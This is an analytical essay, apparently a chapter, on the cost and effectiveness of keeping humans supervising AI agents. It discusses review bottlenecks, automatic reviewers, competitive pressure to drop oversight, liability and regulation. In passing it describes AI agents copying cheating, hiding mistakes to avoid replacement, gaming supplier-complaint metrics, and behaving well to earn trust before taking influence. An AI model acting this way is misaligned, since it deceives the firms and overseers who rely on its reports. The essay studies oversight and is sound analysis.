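**Speed.** A chief executive makes perhaps a few dozen major decisions between quarterly board meetings. Grab's system allocates 5,000 trips a minute, or more than 600 million in the same period. Its mistakes are small and the company can correct the model afterwards, so a slow supervisor is good enough. A slow supervisor is not enough when a fast system can do something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Hard limits on such actions give the supervisor more time to step in, provided that someone foresaw which actions to limit.

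**Independent rivals.** If two systems are each wrong once in 100 cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. If they share the same weakness, both may be wrong once in 100, and their agreement will falsely reassure the patient. A second copy of the same model is therefore a poor second opinion. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies outperformed models that reviewed their own or a related model's work, which suggests that their errors are partly independent. The experiments in which agents copied a teammate's cheating are a reason to keep the rivals from seeing each other's work.

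Laypeople manage to supervise experts largely because they can call on the experts' peers. A board hires an auditor who can read accounts about as well as the finance director who prepared them. Other doctors set the exams that a surgeon must pass, and testify when a patient sues. Once an AI system is better than every human specialist, its only peers are other AI systems. The layperson then has to trust one AI system's report about another, even if checking the work is easier than doing it.

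Some results are easy to see. A patient can tell whether her knee still hurts, and a firm can tell whether its suppliers got paid. Other results take decades to appear or never become clear. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) compares older police software with general-purpose AI. A face-matching program has a known error rate because its task has a right answer. A general-purpose model's summary of evidence may be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the fact that matters, so people have to agree on what counts as an error before they can calculate an error rate.

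Supervision of human advisers often fails for the same reason. Enron had a board of directors and a leading audit firm when it collapsed in 2001. But a human adviser produces perhaps a few reports a week, which a suspicious client can have someone check line by line, whereas an AI system can produce thousands.

**Shared interests.** Clients rarely know exactly what their lawyer wants, but they can make good guesses and penalize betrayal. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. He has no adult allies, and he can't tell from interviews, work trials or references which candidates care about his interests and which are only good at seeming to.

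In real life, a court would appoint a guardian for the child in Cotra's example, and an adult judge would supervise the guardian. The example is frightening because the child has no competent people on his side, so it applies fully only if people have no AI systems they can trust to help them. The premise that fits AI worst is that an expert can be penalised for doing harm. A surgeon who harms patients may lose her licence and her income, but a model has neither. Fines and lawsuits fall on the company, and they change the model's behaviour only if the company knows how to change it. Axios reports that the question of who would be liable for medical AI's errors is largely unaddressed, and epocrates notes that current rules assume a supervising human.

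AI Impacts also gives the main counterargument, which is that people already own software far better than they are at many tasks, and it doesn't generally disempower them. For example, someone who loses to a chess program can still turn it off. This is good evidence that superior ability alone is not a threat. It is weaker evidence about agents that manage money, write software and deal with other agents, because a chess program can't do anything outside the game.

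**Dismissal.** In some ways an AI agent is easier to dismiss than an employee. The building firm can cancel its agent tonight, without notice or severance pay, and start using a competitor's in the morning. But this advantage depends on the firm having an alternative. If every available agent has the same fault, and nobody on staff can still trace a payment, the firm will have to keep its agent.

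The threat of dismissal also makes most employees behave better. It gives no such reason to an AI system that is indifferent to being replaced, and it gives any other system a reason to hide its mistakes. If the firm replaces every agent it catches cheating, it could also end up with agents whose cheating is harder to catch. It can reduce that danger by using evidence the agents can't alter, such as statements directly from the bank and complaints from suppliers.

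## What does it cost to keep a person in the loop?

The building firm's director needs an hour or two a month to go through bank statements and supplier complaints. A clerk who approves every payment needs far more time, and the firm has to pay the clerk's wages and wait for each approval. The delay matters more as the agent gets faster, because the clerk's approvals take up a larger share of the total time.

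### How a human step limits speed

Suppose a job takes ten hours, two of which a person spends reviewing the work. An agent does the other eight hours of work ten times faster, in 48 minutes. The whole job now takes 2 hours and 48 minutes, about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if the agent finished instantly, the review would still take two hours, so the job can never run more than five times faster.

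In general, if a share *h* of a job's time needs a person and the rest runs *s* times faster, the whole job runs

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. As *s* grows, the gain approaches 1/*h*, so a person who accounts for 5 percent of the original time sets a ceiling of 20.

The same arithmetic gives the reward for dropping the review:

| Agent's speed-up | Time with review | Time without review | Gain from dropping the review |
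|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 8 hours | 1.25 times faster |
| 10 times | 2 hours 48 minutes | 48 minutes | 3.5 times faster |
| 100 times | 2 hours 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 26 times faster |
| 1,000 times | 2 hours | 29 seconds | 251 times faster |

Dropping the review saves two hours in every row. Two hours hardly matter to a supplier who expects payment this week, but without reviews, a research team whose experiments each depend on the last could run 26 experiments in the time it now needs for one.

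A firm with many unrelated jobs can let its agents start new ones while finished work waits for review. The reviewer's time then limits how many jobs the firm can complete. At two hours a job, she can review 20 in a 40-hour week, no matter how fast the agents are. Her wages also become a larger share of the cost as the agents get cheaper. If the review costs $60 and the agent's part falls from $100 to $1, the review's share of the total rises from 38 percent to 98 percent.

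The reviewer's time is fixed in the formula, but firms can change it. A clearer display that halved the review to one hour would raise the ceiling from five to ten. Agents that write longer reports would lower the ceiling.

### Waiting for the reviewer

The two hours leave out any time that finished work waits in a queue before the reviewer gets to it. In the simplest textbook queue, where requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is *b* / (1 − *b*) times the length of an average check, where *b* is the share of her time that she is busy. If a clerk takes two minutes on average to check a payment, payments wait an average of two minutes when she is busy half the time, 18 minutes when she is busy 90 percent of the time, and 38 minutes at 95 percent. Fast approval therefore requires reviewers who have nothing to do for much of the day, which is expensive.

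Software teams have run into this problem. Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering work, reported in 2025 that teams with high AI use merged 98 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program) and that their review times rose by 91 percent. These teams may differ from others in more than their AI use, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

Driverless cars need less human time because they need help only occasionally. In 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors later shut down, said that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time and that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At 3 percent, one assistant could serve 33 cars if no two ever needed help at once. But requests do overlap, and a stuck car can block a street, so a fleet needs more assistants than that.

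This kind of supervision becomes cheaper as the cars improve, but it depends on each car recognising that it needs help. An assistant who answers requests from 20 cars isn't watching any of them for mistakes the car itself has missed.

### What Anthropic measured in its own workforce

Anthropic has reorganised much of its work around agents, and Wilmers and colleagues measured how this affected its staff and hiring. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran themselves were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to one for the research organisation.

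*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. If that is right, an agent that worked twice as fast would shorten the average session by only a tenth, while a person who always answered at once would shorten it by four-fifths.

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) also gives estimates, by department, of how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, and finance staff 43. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, but a week has only 168. Nobody needs to read every line an agent produces, just as a manager doesn't read an employee's rough notes. But an engineer who did nothing else for 40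 hours would get through less than a tenth of the output, so someone or something has to choose what the engineer reads.

Employees have responded by building ways to manage their agents. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) calls this "meta-work", which includes writing instructions for agents, reviewing their plans and setting up dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work grew from 10 percent of the average employee's interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. The number of written rules employees keep for their agents grew from several hundred to 8,500 within a year. Some employees now have one agent sort the requests that others send. Sorting is useful because agents can make trivial requests sound urgent. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger.

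All of these figures come from one unusual company, which sells the agents it studied and hasn't published the raw data. The waiting time probably includes some hours when people were asleep or at lunch. If agents worked six hours for each employee's hour and were idle for four fifths of every session, the average employee would have about 30 sessions open at once. That number is so high partly because the study adds up the hours of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts within one session.

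The six-to-one ratio is also approximate. Token Runner notes that the study assumed a 40-hour week for employees, so the true ratio would be lower if they worked longer. Hochstein adds that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A business pays no salary for an idle agent, so 80 percent idle time is much less wasteful than it would be for an employee.

Outsiders may eventually be able to check such numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular measures of how well people oversee the company's agents. Anthropic also says it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

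### How users change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the typical Claude Code turn, the time the agent works before it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth didn't jump when new models came out, so the company infers that existing models could already do more alone than people let them.

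Experienced users are more likely than beginners to watch the agent instead of approving each action. By 750 sessions, users approved all actions automatically in over 40 percent of sessions, about twice as often as beginners. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 to 9 percent of turns. Watching saves time because approval prompts stop the agent at every step, while a user who watches stops it only when she sees a reason to. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start.

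People were also less involved in complex work. On Anthropic's wider platform, the study found some human involvement in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. An AI model estimated these figures from records and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Complex tasks have more steps, so waiting for a person to approve each one would delay them the most.

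The agent can make up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. We don't know whether it asked at the right moments.

Most of this evidence concerns software, which users can test by running it. Anthropic expects that trust may grow more slowly in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking the work can take considerable effort. The formula's *h* is larger in those fields and harder to reduce, so a firm there has more to gain from dropping the review but is less able to tell what it would lose.

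### Checking less, or letting a machine check

The simplest way to cut the cost is to require fewer approvals. Anthropic's autonomy study estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions, such as sending an email to a customer, were irreversible. A firm that required approval only for those would eliminate more than 99 percent of approval requests, but it would have to accept the risk that a reversible action can do damage before anyone reverses it.

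But exemptions tend to spread. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost any code. Anthropic found that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Another shortcut is to combine requests. Kin, which Fortin's company sells for managing agents, groups requests once an app sends more than ten in a minute and lets the user answer the whole group at once.

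A firm can also *check a sample*. Suppose the building firm's agent makes 3,000 payments a month and the clerk checks 150 of them at random. Her work falls by 95 percent. If 30 payments are wrong and she recognises every error she sees, she has a 79 percent chance of finding at least one. If only three are wrong, the chance is 14 percent. She checks most payments too late or never, so sampling helps correct an agent that repeats a mistake but gives little protection against a single ruinous one.

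With *review by exception*, the clerk sees only cases that a rule or a model has flagged, such as a changed bank account. This uses her time much better than random sampling, as long as the filter flags the problem payments. She can't catch problems in payments it doesn't flag, so a careful firm would also give her a few of those to check.

More firms are using an AI reviewer to approve agents' actions. Anthropic made its automatic reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. A similar reviewer from Cursor, which makes a programming tool, blocks about 4 percent of the actions it examines. After a block, the agent usually gets an explanation and tries another way, so users are interrupted in only about 7 percent of chats that use the reviewer.

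Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automatic reviewer produce about 25 percent more pull requests than those who don't, though they may be keener users anyway. Even if the reviewer caused the whole increase, it is far less than the fivefold gain that would follow if waiting for people took up 80 percent of the time and all of that waiting disappeared. Permission prompts are probably a small part of the waiting. A programmer still has to decide what to build next and read the finished changes, and removing the prompts speeds up neither task.

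Replacing manual approval with an automatic reviewer didn't obviously make the work more dangerous. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3 percent of those with manual approval involved serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic reviewer. Users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, which would explain some of the difference. But a firm that reads these figures will find it hard to justify paying for manual approval, which is slower.

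### Moving people up or taking them out

When a firm stops requiring human approval, the person who gave it may leave or take on a different kind of supervision. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Anthropic's models. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles. According to a Chinese account of the interviews, 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), two thirds of the companies had hired less because of AI, but only two had abolished posts and dismissed the people in them.

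The companies were all Anthropic customers. The researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy (Faisal, 2026, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*). The interviews are good evidence that firms can reorganise supervision without dismissing many people, but they can't show how common this is.

Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs*, quotes Anthropic's description of an approach that moves workers "toward the tasks that AI can’t yet accomplish". The word "yet" implies that this arrangement is temporary. An Anthropic design team that used to write short texts for the company's website began using AI for them in spring 2026, then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. If agents learn to write good tests, the team will have to change tasks again.

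Reorganisation can also increase the time people spend on review. The Chinese account describes law firms where junior and senior lawyers now go through AI drafts together so that the juniors learn to judge them. Other firms create review work by accident, when some heavy users of AI send what their colleagues call "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of generated instructions for the IT department. The sender spends a few seconds on a message that takes the recipient more than ten minutes to understand, so a firm that counts only the sender's time will think it has saved money.

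Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) describes the need for people as either a bottleneck or a "force multiplier". The building firm's clerk could be either. If she spends two minutes on each of 3,000 payments a month, she works 100 hours and delays every supplier's payment. If she spends ten hours phoning about changed bank accounts, checking a sample and correcting the agent's rules, nearly all payments go out immediately and she may stop more thefts than before.

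The speed formula therefore gives firms a strong reason to take people out of the loop, but a much weaker reason to stop supervising from over the loop. If a person's part takes one thousandth of a job's original time, the job can become at most 1,000 times faster. The director who reviews her agent once a quarter costs the firm almost nothing, and a competitor would gain almost nothing by doing without her. But she might not learn of a stolen payment until three months after the theft.

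## Does competition push supervisors out, and can rules keep them in?

A building firm that keeps its clerk has to pay her even if its rivals have dropped theirs. Several researchers think this pressure, across an economy, will remove people first from routine approvals and eventually from the large decisions made by a director over the loop. If they are right, permanent supervision fails the incentive condition, however good the supervisors are.

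### How competition could remove supervisors

The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems come to do more and more work faster, more cheaply and at least as well as people, so an organisation gains by letting them act without waiting for approval.
2. Organisations that keep people in the loop lose customers, money or battles to those that don't.
3. Nobody can stop this alone, and the rivals fail to agree on stopping together.
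4. As AI takes over more decisions, people lose the means to notice that something is going wrong and the power to reverse it.

If all four hold, people end up supervising in name only, though no one ever decided that they should.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how a company might gradually stop supervising its AI. At first, staff carefully check the advertisements the AI makes. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, the company drops the checks "in the name of efficiency". Then it stops writing detailed briefs and asks for a campaign like the last successful one. The AI can follow such broad instructions better if it can also spend money and hire people, so the company lets it do both.

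Competition then spreads the practice through what Hendrycks treats as natural selection. Selection needs variation, some resemblance between generations, and variants that spread at different rates. AI agents meet all three conditions, because firms customise them, copy the ones that work and abandon the rest. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break the law. Systems that are hard to switch off also tend to stay in use longer.

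But selection favours whatever the environment rewards, which may be obedience. Breeders selected dogs for obedience over thousands of years. Hendrycks accepts that companies have some commercial reasons to make AI safe but thinks the demand for performance outweighs them. He points out that engineers could inspect the rules of the chess computer Deep Blue, while today's language models acquire abilities that their developers neither planned nor noticed before release. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that buyers will give up obedience, because an agent that ignores instructions is a worse product.

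AI developers face a version of the same choice. Ajeya Cotra, of the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more and more on AI in their own safety work. Checking everything the AI does slows the company down, but if people don't, Cotra warns, they may "hand the AIs the power to take over" unless other methods have made the AI's work trustworthy.

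Supervision from over the loop seemed cheap enough to survive, since a quarterly review costs a firm almost nothing. But it depends on figures and complaints that still show how well the agent is doing its job. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that powerful systems will get better at improving what people measure, and that the measures will gradually stop tracking what people care about. Suppose the building firm trains its agent to reduce complaints from suppliers. The agent might do so by paying on time, or by making complaints harder to file. The director could notice the trick and choose a better measure. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while, until the whole arrangement is too complicated for human reasoning to fix. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly warns that people may come to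 need AI auditors because they can no longer follow the audit trails alone.

Christiano thinks that states that try to slow down will fall behind economically and militarily, but his forecast is conditional on developers failing to make AI systems that try to do what their users intend. If developers succeed, competition might still remove the clerk, but a complaint figure would be less likely to mislead the director.

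Jan Kulveit and colleagues made the broadest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI fills those roles, people could lose influence even if AI never rebels. For example, a government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care what voters want. Those companies can then use their wealth to shape politics and culture, which makes it harder for voters to recover their influence. Kulveit and his co-authors think the loss could become effectively irreversible. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also predicts that AI systems will become embedded in society in ways that people can't undo.

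Tom Davidson doubts that the process would be so hard to stop. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond, with help from powerful AI unless it is badly misaligned. He adds that giving decisions to an aligned AI might increase people's effective control, since human leaders can be selfish and incompetent. His first argument holds only if people recognise the problem while they can still act, and Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Recognising the problem may not be enough either, since fishing fleets have often exhausted a stock over decades while scientists monitored it.

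*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A limit on capability would therefore interrupt the process, but it would not necessarily restore what people had already given up. Claude Code's users, for example, have already handed over many approvals to current systems.

### A game between two firms

A game with two firms shows why firms might drop their supervisors even if they would all prefer to keep them. Each firm decides whether to keep its supervisors. The table gives one firm's yearly profit in points.

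| | Rival keeps supervisors | Rival drops supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps supervisors** | 3 | 1 |
| **Firm drops supervisors** | 4 | 2 |

If the rival keeps its supervisors, the firm earns 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If the rival drops its supervisors, the firm earns 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by dropping its supervisors whatever the other does, so both drop them and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both kept them.

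Now suppose a firm that drops its supervisors must expect to pay for the harm that follows. If its expected liability is 1.5 points, dropping them earns 2.5 against a rival that keeps its supervisors and 0.5 against one that doesn't. Keeping them earns 3 and 1 in the same two cases, so both firms keep them. Any expected liability above 1 point has this effect.

One point of expected liability can require a very large damages award. Suppose a point is worth $1 million and unsupervised agents cause one serious accident every 50 years that a supervisor would have prevented. If victims can prove their case half the time, the firm has a 1 percent chance of paying in any year, so the damages must exceed $100 million. If better agents reduce the accidents to one in 500 years, the damages must exceed $1 billion. A firm worth $40 million can't pay either amount, and its owners can't lose more than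 they invested. Lawmakers could require insurance, or fine firms for operating without a supervisor whether or not anyone gets hurt.

The firms might also keep their supervisors without a law if they play the game every year. If each firm would respond to a rival dropping its supervisors by dropping its own for good, the firm that moves first gains one point this year and loses one point in every later year. It loses overall if it values next year's profit at more than half of this year's, as most firms do. But this only works if each firm can see whether the other is still supervising its AI. A rival's staff list may show a clerk without showing whether she reads anything before she clicks "approve". In an industry with 200 firms, at least one will probably drop its supervisors for the one-point gain.

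The one-point gain from dropping supervisors is an assumption. It is plausible if the supervisor is a clerk who delays every payment, but much less so if the supervisor is a director who spends an afternoon a quarter on reviews. A firm may even lose by dropping its supervisors if customers will pay more for work that a person has checked.

### The market's own reasons for control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial pressure to favour control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They also think companies will give a system important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. Companies would stop using a system that took instructions too literally, or stole paperclips to meet an urgent request, long before they let it run a factory.

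Companies do race to cut safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor list several examples from American history, including fire safety in clothing factories, hygiene in meatpacking and steamboat safety. They say these races happened because companies could make others bear the consequences of their carelessness, and that each race ended once regulation made companies bear them themselves. Their recent example is driverless cars, where Waymo, which was cautious, leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence to operate, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its driverless car unit. They believe safety contributed to Waymo's success, but four or five companies are too few to rule out other reasons, such as Waymo's early start and its parent company's money.

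Hendrycks describes much the same process as Narayanan and Kapoor, in which a company gives a system more freedom after seeing it do well. Narayanan and Kapoor think this filters out bad systems, while Hendrycks thinks it is how supervision ends. They disagree about whether a good record on small tasks reliably predicts behaviour on large ones. Christiano gives a reason to doubt that it does, because an influence-seeking system would also behave well while it was earning trust. Even an ordinary system might meet conditions in the larger task that never arose in the smaller one.

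Once an AI system makes fewer mistakes than its supervisor, a well-built system running without one is no longer "poorly controlled" in any sense that costs the company money. In Chanda and colleagues' study of skin disease, doctors who had the last word were less accurate than the AI alone. If a clinic had the same results and paid for every wrong answer, it would save money by taking away the doctors' power to overrule the AI. Liability gives companies a reason to avoid harm, and they will pay for supervisors only while supervisors help them avoid it.

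The market is an even worse safeguard when the harm falls on others. If the building firm pays a thief, it loses its own money. But if a landlord's AI agent wrongly rejects a tenant, the landlord fills the flat with someone else, and the rejected family may never learn of the mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it is similarly hard to trace a social media harm to the recommendation system that may have caused it. A plane crash is investigated and the manufacturer is known, but much of the work that companies want to give AI agents, such as screening applicants and answering complaints, seems closer to social media in how hard its harms are to trace.

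### Pilots, lift operators and launch officers

Several older jobs show what can happen to a human supervisor once a machine can do the work. Push-button lifts existed by about 1900, but passengers distrusted them, and operators stayed for decades. New York's operators went on strike in 1945 and kept huge numbers of people from their offices. Over the next few years, building owners increasingly chose automatic lifts. The economist James Bessen later examined 270 occupations in the 1950 American census and found that lift operator was the only one automation had eliminated.

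Lift operators are gone, but public inspectors still examine lifts, and passengers have an alarm button. A rule therefore keeps a person supervising the lift from over the loop. The inspection costs little, and no owner gains much by avoiding it.

Airliners have kept more of their crew. Around 1950, a long-haul crew often included two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Automation removed all but the pilots, and in 1981 an American presidential task force concluded, against the wishes of many pilots, that a crew of two could safely fly the new jets. Regulators have held the number at two since then. When manufacturers wanted to leave one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise, the European Union's aviation safety agency concluded in 2025 that nobody had shown this to be as safe as having two.

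The two-pilot rule is easy to keep for several reasons. It binds every airline, so none can undercut the others by flying with one pilot. Inspectors can check compliance by counting the people in the cockpit. The pilots' own lives are at stake, and a co-pilot who costs $150 an hour adds only $1 an hour per passenger on a plane carrying 150. But the rule can't guarantee that the second pilot is paying attention, and it has lasted partly because regulators still think that pilot is useful. An earlier rule requiring a flight engineer ended when the evidence changed.

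Nuclear launch is the clearest case of a decision that rivals want to keep in human hands. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command system, so the agreement rests on self-interest. A country with missiles on submarines can strike back after an attack, so it gains little from responding within seconds, while a mistaken launch could lead to its own destruction.

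In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five. He was relying on knowledge of war that the system lacked, not on a better reading of the satellite signals. A future president might keep the formal decision but be told by an AI system that an attack is certain, with no time or independent evidence to question it. That would satisfy the agreement, but the supervision would be nominal.

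### Conventional war

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument because, they say, it involves secret capabilities and unusual dynamics. They have good reason to exclude it. Courts can penalize a company that cuts corners, but they can't reliably penalize a state that does so to win a war, and a state that waits for human approval may lose soldiers, territory or the war.

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the military analyst Paul Scharre described a possible tipping point at which combat moves too fast for people to respond and they must be out of the loop completely. He asked, "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" Scharre believes human control over warfare is essential. Governments may agree and still fear that their enemies won't. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, raised this worry publicly in 2016.

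Air defence reached this point long ago, because an incoming missile may leave only seconds for a decision. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later noted that the system ran largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust it. Having operators on the loop, with the power to intervene, did not prevent these deaths.

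In the 2026 war on Iran, the problem extended to choosing targets. Newsweek (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. If 20 officers had split the reviews and worked around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. The actual number of reviewers isn't public, and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war.

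One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports that cite American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir disputes the claim about AI and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

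Nobody outside the investigation can yet say whether the software contributed. Even if Palantir is right, human supervision could still have failed. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer who checked the target against the same intelligence would have found nothing wrong, just as the building firm's clerk found nothing wrong with the cement payment. A person at the end of the process helps only if they have time and a separate source of information, such as a recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the street.

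A treaty that required human approval for each strike would also be very hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles and watch test sites. But an army could remove the approval step by changing its software, or keep the step and give officers only four seconds to complete it. Neither side could verify how carefully the other's officers were considering each strike.

### What European law requires

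The best-known legal duty of human oversight for civilian AI is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose job applicants, assess creditworthiness or assist the police. The building firm's invoice agent would probably fall outside it. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

The article requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The level of oversight required depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must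 generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement, under which Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

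Article 14 is better than a rule that only requires a signature, because it covers the understanding and power an overseer needs. But it mainly regulates design. A developer can provide a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and an employer can appoint a trained person to use them. None of this shows that the person catches errors, and telling people about automation bias doesn't cure them of it.

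### Responsibility without control

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, raised a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He compared 41 policies with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. Worse, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems, because officials can answer criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision.

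Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system. This would have exposed the problem in many of the experiments described above, where reviewers missed most of the errors. It would also delay or prevent the use of some flawed systems that still do better than the officials they would assist. A fair test has to compare the new arrangement with the old one, including the mistakes made under each.

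Four years later, Relins and Birks found that British police strategies still relied mainly on expert evaluation and a human in the loop. They add that older systems, such as face-matching programs, took specialists, data and money to build, which helped limit their number, so auditors could keep up. An officer can now put a general-purpose model to a new use by writing a prompt. Relins and Birks want police forces to stop using such models in operations until there is adequate evidence that they are safe. They also want a national body with the authority to decide when the evidence is adequate.

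Bad supervision can also harm the supervisor. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

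In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over when necessary, had been looking at a phone. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. American accident investigators faulted the operator but also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against inattention. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the operator, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

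The operator did neglect the job, so the blame wasn't entirely misplaced. But the case shows how a supervisor can change the game between the two firms. If the clerk takes the blame for an accident, the firm's expected liability may fall below one point. The firm then has a reason to keep her on staff but no reason to make sure she can do the work. A badly designed rule can therefore increase the number of human supervisors while making supervision less effective.

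### What an inspector would have to check

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of success for an overseer. The easiest is taking over when the system stops working or reaches its limits. Catching the system's errors is harder. The hardest is overruling the system only when it is wrong, so that the person and the system together do better than either alone. A law that requires "effective" oversight without specifying the level lets a company aim for the easiest.

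Suppose that the building firm's country passed a law requiring effective supervision of payments. The inspector would need evidence on several points:

- **Detection.** What share of planted errors does the clerk catch, and how many good payments does she wrongly stop?
- **Attention.** Are her results as good in the last hour of a shift as in the first?
- **Information.** Can she check a payment against something that didn't come from the agent, such as a phone call to the supplier?
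- **Power.** When she refuses, does the payment actually stop, and does her manager accept the delay?
- **Outcome.** Does the firm lose less money with her than without her?

The inspector can get some of these answers with fairly little effort. With 100 planted errors, a catch rate of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, which is precise enough to tell a careful reviewer from one who stops one error in eight. The firm must not know which errors are coming, or it will train the clerk to catch only those. The clerk would have to retake the test whenever the agent changed, which may be every few months.

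Outcomes are harder to measure. The firm could let a randomly chosen half of its small payments through without review and compare the losses. Nobody could run that test on rare disasters, and running it on prison sentences would be unethical. For the open-ended work that Relins and Birks discuss, such as summarizing the evidence in a case, the inspector would first need agreement on what counts as an error.

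Permanent supervision is also harder to defend if the inspector finds that the clerk stops more good payments than bad ones. A law meant to improve results should then let the firm replace her with something better. A law that requires a person regardless would keep her in place, but its supporters could no longer claim that she makes payments safer. Legislators can still defend such a law on grounds of legitimacy, as with requiring a human judge for defendants, but they should then state that reason and test whether the judge actually makes the decisions.

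### Agreements between countries

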